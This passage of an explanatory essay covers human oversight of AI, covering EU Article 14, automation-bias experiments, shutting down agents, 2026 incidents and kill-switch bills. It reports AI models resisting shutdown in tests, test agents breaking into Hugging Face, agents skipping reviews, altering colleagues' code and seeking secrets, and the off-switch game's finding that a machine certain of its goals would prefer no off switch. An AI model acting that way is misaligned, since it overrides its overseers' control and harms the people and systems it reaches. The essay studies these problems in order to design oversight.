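By contrast, an AI that switched Spain's shunt reactors to keep the voltage within limits would presumably count, since excessive voltage damages equipment. Operators would need a way to stop it, although they could hardly have used it well in the last 22 seconds before the 2025 blackout. It would be more useful to be able to switch the AI off after noticing strange behaviour earlier that morning.

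The draft leaves AI safety components for nuclear energy production to nuclear law, but it may cover the purely electrical parts of a nuclear plant.

None of this is settled. The European Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* reports that the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and planned to adopt the final text by the end of the year. The Commission had apparently not adopted it by early December. Even the final guidelines won't be binding. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

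### Later deadlines and missing standards

The high-risk rules for infrastructure and the other listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported in June that the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had given final approval to the amending law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers keep up to date, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

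Systems already in use on 2 December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, according to McCann FitzGerald. Those that public authorities use must still comply by 2 August 2030. A private water company that installed its AI in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without meeting Article 14.

Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. A provider that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for such standards in 2023, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management. The standard that would cover human oversight was still in development.

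Without an AI standard, makers have little official detail on what a stop button for AI should be like. The standard for factory machines is far more precise about what pressing the button must do. An AI standard would also have to cover questions such as what the system should do with a half-finished task.

### How well people catch an AI's mistakes

Article 14 is based on the assumption that a person can make a high-risk system safer. The main threat to this assumption is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Researchers first described this bias in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning.

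That review also describes an earlier experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The simulated AI made far more mistakes than a hospital would presumably tolerate, so these figures don't carry over directly to practice.

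Part of such a drop may come from seeing a wrong answer, whoever gave it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, separated this effect from the effect of the answer's source. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's work with a mark of 5 out of 10 and told each teacher, at random, that a colleague or an algorithm had given the mark. A list showed which answers were correct, so the teachers could work out that the fair mark was 8 in one version of the work and 2 in the other.

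When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought a colleague had given it ended up an average of 1.39 points from the fair mark, compared with 1.59 for those who thought it came from an algorithm. After statistical adjustment, the distance from the fair mark was 22% larger with the algorithm. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no clear difference. The original mark was three points off, so teachers removed only about half of the error even when they believed a colleague had made it.

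People also miss errors because they don't know enough to recognise them. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked supposedly AI-generated figures against tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. They caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required them to apply the rules for what counted as a valid figure, even though every screen included a reminder of those rules.

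Some participants had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's. They rejected fewer figures, much as Herrmann expects workers to avoid a stop button that causes them trouble. Their overall accuracy didn't fall, because they also rejected fewer correct figures. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth made no real difference. Participants who were sceptical of AI did better, but this is only a correlation, and fewer than half of all participants answered the survey about their attitudes.

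Whether such reviewers reduce the total number of errors depends on how often the AI is wrong. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of good outputs that the reviewer spoils. The reviewer helps only if

c × e > f × (1 − e).

Suppose the AI is wrong 2% of the time. A reviewer who corrects 82% of its errors helps as long as they spoil fewer than about 1 in 60 good outputs. If they correct only 31%, the limit is about 1 in 160. If the AI improves until it is wrong 0.2% of the time, even the better reviewer must spoil fewer than about 1 in 600. (This treats all errors as equally bad.)

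Human oversight can also fail for reasons other than automation bias. *Human AI interactions in public sector decision making* reports that people overrode an algorithm's advice when the evidence contradicted it, but followed advice selectively when it matched ethnic stereotypes. A reviewer who shares an AI's biases is a poor check on it, even if they distrust machines.

### Whether better oversight would solve the problem

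The legal and policy scholar Ben Green used evidence of this kind to criticise oversight rules in general. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. He also thinks the policies do harm, because a nominal human check makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms and for agencies and vendors to avoid blame.

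Green would require an agency to first justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the case before the algorithm is adopted. Similarly, under FDA guidance, device makers should test whether users can intervene. Green's argument applies less well to infrastructure, because it concerns government decisions, many of them about people, where the right answer is often disputed, whereas a water company's operator can check a second pressure gauge.

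Melanie Fink, a legal scholar, raises a related concern in *Human Oversight under Article 14 of the EU AI Act* (2025). Article 14 obliges makers to enable oversight, but this doesn't ensure that the oversight works. For example, the overseer must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, but a person can be aware of a bias and still have it.

Making people aware that an AI can make errors may help a little. In one experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who had been warned said afterwards that they had noticed errors in the AI's results, compared with 81.6% of the others. But noticing that an AI makes errors is easier than identifying which output is wrong.

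Defenders of human oversight reply that it works when people have enough time, information, training and authority. This is plausible, and in many of the failures in this history at least one of these was missing. FirstEnergy's staff lacked information, and the Ethiopian Airlines crew had very little time. But meeting one condition isn't enough. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in which doctors trained in using AI could choose whether to consult it. According to Patel, who writes a newsletter on healthcare innovation, doctors who received flawed AI advice scored 14 percentage points below a control group that received error-free AI advice and averaged 84.9%. Because both groups had AI advice, the trial doesn't show that the doctors would have done better without it.

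A non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), offers practical advice on achieving good oversight. It covers displays suited to each user's expertise, training followed by an assessment, and clear responsibilities for the provider and the deployer. Under the guide, people must be able to deactivate the system immediately, whatever its level of autonomy, and the organisation should have a plan for keeping its service going afterwards.

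The guide's best idea is a *forced-error mode*, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs during testing and training. In AESIA's example, an AI proposes an unsuitable insulin dose, and the doctor has to spot it and enter the right one. The share of errors caught gives an organisation a direct estimate of *c* in the formula above. The test needs a fair number of planted errors, because a doctor who catches 18 out of 20 might have a true catch rate anywhere from about 68% to 99%.

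AESIA restricts forced errors to test environments because a planted error in real use could hurt somebody. People who know they are being tested are probably more alert than usual, so the results may overstate how well they perform in normal work. Airport X-ray scanners avoid this problem by inserting images of fake weapons during normal screening and notifying the screener immediately afterwards. A water company could do the same with a simulated alert, as long as the valves couldn't respond to it.

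The guide is much weaker on how quickly a person would have to act. It usually recommends that a person validate every action of a high-risk system, even when there are many, and it applies this to its example of an insulin pump. That pump seems to work slowly, with a doctor checking each dose before the patient takes it. With automated pumps that adjust the dose every five minutes, a doctor with 50 patients would have to approve an adjustment every six seconds, day and night. For these pumps, requiring a doctor's approval would be worse than the present arrangement, in which the patient can step in.

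### Reasons for a person other than catching errors

The American law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price think much of this debate takes too narrow a view of what the person is for. *Humans in the Loop* (2023) lists several roles besides correcting errors. A person may keep a service running when the machine fails, explain or justify a decision, slow a process down, or take responsibility for the outcome. A person may also be there out of respect for whoever the decision affects.

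If a family loses its housing benefit, a caseworker who hears them out may reach the same decision as an algorithm would and be no better at detecting mistakes. Many people would still want the hearing, because they object to a machine alone deciding something so important about their lives. The experiments on automation bias don't refute this objection.

Dignity matters much less when an AI closes a water valve, but accountability still matters. A hospital that loses its water will want to know who is responsible and who can make sure it doesn't happen again. The person held responsible needs real power over the system. Otherwise, requiring a human mainly provides someone to blame, a danger that Crootof, Kaminski and Price also discuss. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber, which had designed the system.

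Crootof, Kaminski and Price therefore want lawmakers to state clearly which role a person should fill and to design the rules around it. Under Article 14, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. This is broad enough to include most of the roles, so the water company can't tell from it which one its operator has. An operator who must catch false alarms needs an independent pressure reading. One who must restore the supply after the AI fails needs regular practice with the valves, and may not need to watch the AI at all.

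## Emergency shutdown of general-purpose AI models and agents

The EU's AI Act requires a stop button or something similar on high-risk AI. It is fairly clear what the button should stop on a water company's valve controller, but much less clear for a *general-purpose model*, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which millions of people may be using at once for very different purposes. Some people use the model through an *agent*, which carries out tasks by itself, such as running code, sending emails or paying bills.

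### What there is to switch off

Suppose a furniture shop uses an agent to reorder stock. The agent's model decides what to buy, but it only produces text. Perez explains that a model that is supposed to send an email only outputs a request to send it. A separate controlling program carries out such requests, using passwords or digital keys to the shop's accounts.

An AI company makes the model and rents servers from a cloud company to run it. A software firm runs the controlling program, and the shop has accounts with its bank and suppliers. Each of them can stop something, but none can stop everything:

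| What somebody stops | Who can do it | What may keep running |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The AI company or the cloud company | The controlling program, which might switch to another company's model |
| The controlling program | The software firm | Orders it has already placed, and other programs it has started |
| Access to an account | The shop, or the bank or supplier that provides the account | The agent's work in all its other accounts |

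Stopping the model would also cut off all its other users, so the shop's owner would do better to block the agent's access to the bank.

Shutting down an agent does not cancel the instructions it has already sent. Suppose an agent misreads a stock list and places an order for chairs every ten seconds. If the owner takes five minutes to notice and another minute to shut it down, the suppliers will have received 36 orders. Some digital keys also keep working until they expire, even after someone revokes them, because the service checks only their expiry time.

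Stopping an agent halfway through a task can also do damage. If it was moving customer records to a new database and deleting the old copies as it went, a sudden halt could leave the records split between the two databases. According to a survey that Perez cites, many agents in use have no rollback function to undo unfinished work. The order of shutdown steps therefore matters, as it does in a chemical plant. The owner might block payments first, let the agent finish the record it is moving, and then stop the program.

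TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, an opinion piece by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, points out that large organisations run thousands of models, agents and outside services. Shutting them all down to stop one agent could do more harm than the agent. The executive recommends knowing which keys and network connections each agent has, so that staff can revoke them without affecting anything else. This is good advice for an organisation's own agents, but it doesn't help against an agent that belongs to somebody else.

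Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) conclude that no single actor can ensure that agents are safe, because responsibility is spread across developers, users, cloud companies and open-source projects. Some developers publish their models' *weights*, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone can download and run such a model, and the developer can't recall the copies. On common benchmarks, these models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones.

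A stop command also has to come from the right person, because an agent that stops for anyone, as an escalator does, is easy to sabotage. In one case that Perez describes, a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner and told the agent to shut itself down. The agent obeyed, deleted its files and gave him its administrative privileges.

Some models have also resisted shutdown in tests. Perez therefore wants shutdown to depend on controls that the agent can't alter or bypass. The controlling program is conventional software, so whoever runs it can revoke its keys or cut its connection regardless of what the model outputs.

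### June 2026: an order that cut off everyone

On 9 June 2026, the American AI company Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 to the public, with filters that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. A less restricted version, Claude Mythos 5, was available only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers.

Three days later, the US Commerce Department issued an export-control order that suspended access to both versions for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. According to Perez, the government pointed to a demonstrated way around the safeguards. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both versions from everyone.

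The order therefore also cut off Americans, presumably including some who were using Mythos 5 to protect their own systems. According to the headline of an Axios report that Perez cites, Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down. A company can block a service on its own servers in that time, but it can hardly start verifying its users' nationality. Anthropic could have complied much more narrowly if it had built such a check beforehand.

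Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts. Outsiders can't easily judge who was right because the government published neither the order nor a specific security finding.

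Access returned in stages after Anthropic trained a new filter to block the bypass, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July. Perez points out that current rules for stopping AI barely cover how to restart it. Standards for factory machines, by contrast, set strict rules for restarting a machine after an emergency stop.

### July 2026: an intrusion by unknown agents

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the test took part. Hugging Face's security team, which used AI agents of its own, detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

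Hugging Face could act without anyone's permission, and without knowing who owned the agents, because it was only defending its own systems. This is a good argument for making sure that organisations an agent might harm can shut it out. But shutting agents out of one company doesn't switch them off, and they may be able to try another.

A government power to order shutdowns would have been little use until OpenAI traced the agents, because officials wouldn't have known which company to order. They could have told every AI company to stop everything, but that would have done enormous damage to end an intrusion that Hugging Face ended by itself.

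Bengio and colleagues include traceable identity among their ten principles for managing agents. If every agent had to identify its operator when it connected to a service, finding the operator might take minutes instead of days. An agent that is breaking in might not identify itself, so services would have to refuse connections from agents that don't.

### Four questions about any stop

Perez argues that the phrase "kill switch" makes stopping AI sound like a purely technical problem. Any system of rules for stopping a technology has to answer four questions:

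1. What can people stop, at what point and how quickly, and could the stop itself do harm?
2. Who has the authority to stop it, and how can others contest the decision?
3. What evidence is enough to justify a stop?
4. Whose knowledge counts when people make or review that decision?

In June, the answer to the first question was clear enough because Anthropic could cut off access, but the other three questions were in dispute. In July, Hugging Face had the authority to protect its systems and direct evidence of an intrusion, but it could only stop the activity on its own systems.

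The questions make a useful checklist, but they don't cover how to balance one answer against another. Gathering more evidence and holding a fairer hearing both take time. A panel that needs two weeks to reach a sound decision can respond to ongoing misuse of a model, but it can't stop an attack that lasts an afternoon.

### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez also examined about 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI. Two language models from rival companies independently classified each case, following rules Perez had set in advance. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents kept in the analysis, there was no stop.

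When a system could have been stopped but wasn't, the reason depended on the kind of harm. With deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, someone usually had a practical way to intervene, but nobody had clear legal authority to use it. With vehicles, robots and agents, the technical means were mostly missing. New legal powers would therefore help more with the first group, while the second mainly needs companies to build in ways to stop their systems.

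The 80% doesn't measure how often stop buttons fail, because in some cases, such as after a faked video has been published, there may be no running system to stop. The database also depends on people reporting harm, so it probably misses many cases where someone switched a system off in time. Accident records have the same gap, as Lackman and Söderlund noted about plant operators.

Using two language models is a reasonable check, but they can make the same mistake. If a news report doesn't mention how an incident ended, both may conclude that nobody intervened. Perez also found that stops were more common with more autonomous systems, but this doesn't mean that autonomy makes a system easier to stop. A driverless car has brakes and a company under pressure to use them, while a biased scoring program may go unnoticed for years.

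Perez surveyed forty AI laws, standards and other frameworks from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping AI. None fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when the system may run again. South Korean law provides for an "emergency shutdown", but only when a government agency requests it.

Governments can also use laws that weren't written for AI, so a count of AI rules understates what they can do. The June order relied on export controls, which legislators didn't design for switching off a public service. The order worked within hours, which shows that the US government already has considerable power over a cooperative American company, but the government has no settled procedure for using that power.

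Perez proposes that companies be able to stop an agent at every point where a stop is possible, and that authorities have emergency powers over infrastructure, such as cloud services. Regulators and independent evaluators would also have a right to the evidence they need. Because any of these stops might fail, there should be redundant ways to stop an agent and fallbacks that don't depend on AI.

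### The bills in Congress

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the July intrusion, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House of Representatives. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict its AI or shut it down. The company would have to carry out the order itself, since the bill wouldn't give officials a way to do so directly.

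Companies would need to be able to refuse new requests, cut off users, reduce a model's computing power, disable individual capabilities and shut the model down completely. Any order to take these steps would have to be proportionate to the danger. Possible grounds for an order include an AI system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from monitoring, or unintentionally causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and records for investigators.

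According to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), companies that broke the rules could be fined up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating an emergency order.

Lieu argues that AI companies have no legal duty to keep a way to shut down their own systems (Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026)). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law immediately against cyber intrusions. He also fears that companies would do the minimum the law required instead of competing on safety.

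The July intrusion supports Thierer's first point, at least for attacks by unknown agents. His second seems weaker, because companies can exceed a legal minimum, and without one some might do less. The duty to maintain a working shutdown would be useful even if the government never issued an order, since a company may need to stop its own model.

The bill covers only AI that would require more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, that the company offers to outside users, and that earns the company at least $500 million a year. But one of the two models involved in the July intrusion was unreleased. Whether the bill would have covered it may depend on whether a model in testing counts as part of the same technology as the company's revenue-earning products.

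WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) listed the bill and the Frontier Act as under consideration in mid-September. The Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to Perez, Congress had not created any federal system for stopping AI by early October.

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require every advanced model sold in the United States to have a kill switch but let the companies decide when to use it. On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to fast-track the bill by unanimous consent. A single objection could block the request, and Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, objected. The Senate hasn't voted on the bill's merits.

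Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul feared an open-ended requirement would affect AI throughout the economy. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks first. Kennedy replied that another study could cause further delay.

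Paul's example is a better argument for planning a shutdown than for going without one. If a hospital's prescription software runs on a model that somebody has to shut down, the hospital needs an alternative. The House bill could require companies to move such services to a backup or an earlier version of the model.

Kennedy's bill avoids giving the government a new power, but it relies on companies to act against their own financial interests. A company that would lose millions of dollars an hour by stopping its model has a strong reason to wait for more evidence.

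### California's recommendations

In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to fully shut down their models. On 18 September 2026, after the summer's incidents, he ordered state agencies to report by 16 November on whether a kill switch was feasible, but didn't impose one (The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026)). Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as a change of position.

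The resulting report recommends that state officials be able to halt a model if there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people will lose control of it. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, a shutdown order would take effect at once, and the developer could then challenge it in court. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, lift the order once the immediate danger had passed, and investigate what had happened.

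CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the power would apply when companies refuse to contain a system themselves. Developers of large systems would have to show that they can shut down their models. They would also have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.

California argues that the federal government leaves companies to police themselves, and that dangerous incidents may become more frequent unless someone has the authority to act, according to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The proposal addresses several of Anthropic's complaints about the June order by setting a standard of evidence and allowing the company to go to court. The company would still have to shut down before it could contest an order, which is probably unavoidable in an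 emergency, but a mistaken order could do a lot of damage before a judge lifted it.

These are only recommendations. California's legislators can propose bills to carry them out when they return on 7 December.

### Why Britain said no

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in May that would let a minister shut down data centres or AI systems that posed a catastrophic risk. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that data centres would have had to install equipment for this and hold regular emergency exercises. They could have challenged a shutdown in the High Court, and would have had to take precautions before restarting.

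The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones tabled another amendment in September, arguing that the government had no clear legal power to order an emergency shutdown. The government rejected the idea on 11 September. In LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (2026), a spokesperson says that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models there wouldn't stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere.

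The government is right that a British switch can't stop a model running in Texas, but this doesn't answer the case for stopping an attack from a data centre in Britain, one of the situations Sobel's supporters had in mind. A better objection is that the same data centre may also host a hospital's records or a bank's payments, so a minister would need a way to stop one customer's AI and leave everything else running.

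On 19 October, the government tabled its own amendment, which would help it find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen (Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). In the opinion piece *Cyber security*, Miller objects that the new clause applies only after an incident and doesn't require companies to report near misses. His company, HelmGuard, found its agents skipping required reviews and changing colleagues' code. One tried to fetch secrets from a live system, but the company's defences stopped it. The unwanted actions came 50 to 100 steps into a task, so a person who checked only the result would probably have missed them.

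Officials would need information about incidents to use a shutdown power well, although collecting it is no substitute for that power. A minister who does not know how such incidents develop would have little basis for deciding which ones justify a shutdown.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, uses a simple model to study why an AI system would allow a person to switch it off. In the model, a machine is considering an action but isn't sure that the person it works for would want the result. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide.

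Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and that switching off is worth 0. If the machine acts alone, the expected value is

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

A person who never makes a mistake allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so letting that person decide is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The machine gains 4 by leaving the decision to the person, so it has no reason to disable the off switch. Now suppose the person errs with probability *p*, whether the action is good or bad. The value becomes

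0.6 × (1 − p) × 10 − 0.4 × p × 10 = 6 − 10p.

When the supervisor's error rate, p, is 0.1, the expected value with a veto is still 5. At p = 0.4 it falls to 2, the same as letting the machine act alone, and above that the veto does harm. This limit equals the machine's error rate, so a more accurate machine needs a more accurate supervisor for the veto to help.

This result depends on the machine's uncertainty. A machine that was certain its action was good would gain nothing by asking a person, and if the person sometimes made mistakes, it would expect to do better without the switch. Stuart Russell, a co-author of the paper, therefore argues that only a machine that remains unsure of its objective will reliably let people switch it off.

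The calculation's most important assumption is that the machine has the same goals as the person and is unsure only what those goals are. A machine with different goals might have strong reason to avoid being switched off, and people most want to be able to stop machines of that kind. The calculation also assumes that the machine's probabilities are correct and that it cannot mislead the person.

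The example also assumes that asking takes no time and that stopping causes no loss. Suppose instead that stopping causes a loss of 3, because people depend on the service. The veto is then worth 4.8 − 10.6p, and it beats acting alone only if the person errs less than about 26% of the time. Better backups would reduce this loss, so the off switch would be worth having even with a less reliable person in charge.

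The limit of 40% also depends on the good and bad outcomes being equally large. Suppose the bad outcome is −1,000. Acting alone is then worth −394, which is far worse than switching the machine off for good. A very cautious supervisor might block half of the good actions and let through only 1 in 1,000 of the bad ones. With a free stop, this supervisor's veto is worth

0.6 × 0.5 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.001 × 1,000 = 2.6.

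The machine is still worth using even though half of its good actions are lost. As with a bench saw, many needless stops are acceptable if the safety switch also prevents a much worse accident.

Other researchers have tried to make shutdown safe without relying on the machine's uncertainty. Perez describes a proposal by Vincent Conitzer to build an AI whose main goal is to be switched off. A weak system couldn't achieve this by itself, so it would do the useful work people had given it as a second goal. A system strong enough to escape its limits would shut itself down. The design would keep people safe only if developers then stopped building stronger systems, which it can't guarantee.

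Nobody knows how likely an official is to make the right decision when they have an hour to decide whether to halt a model that millions of people use. California's proposed demonstrations would show whether a company can shut its model down, but not whether anyone would order the shutdown at the right time. Officials could estimate that by holding exercises with realistic evidence and some false alarms.
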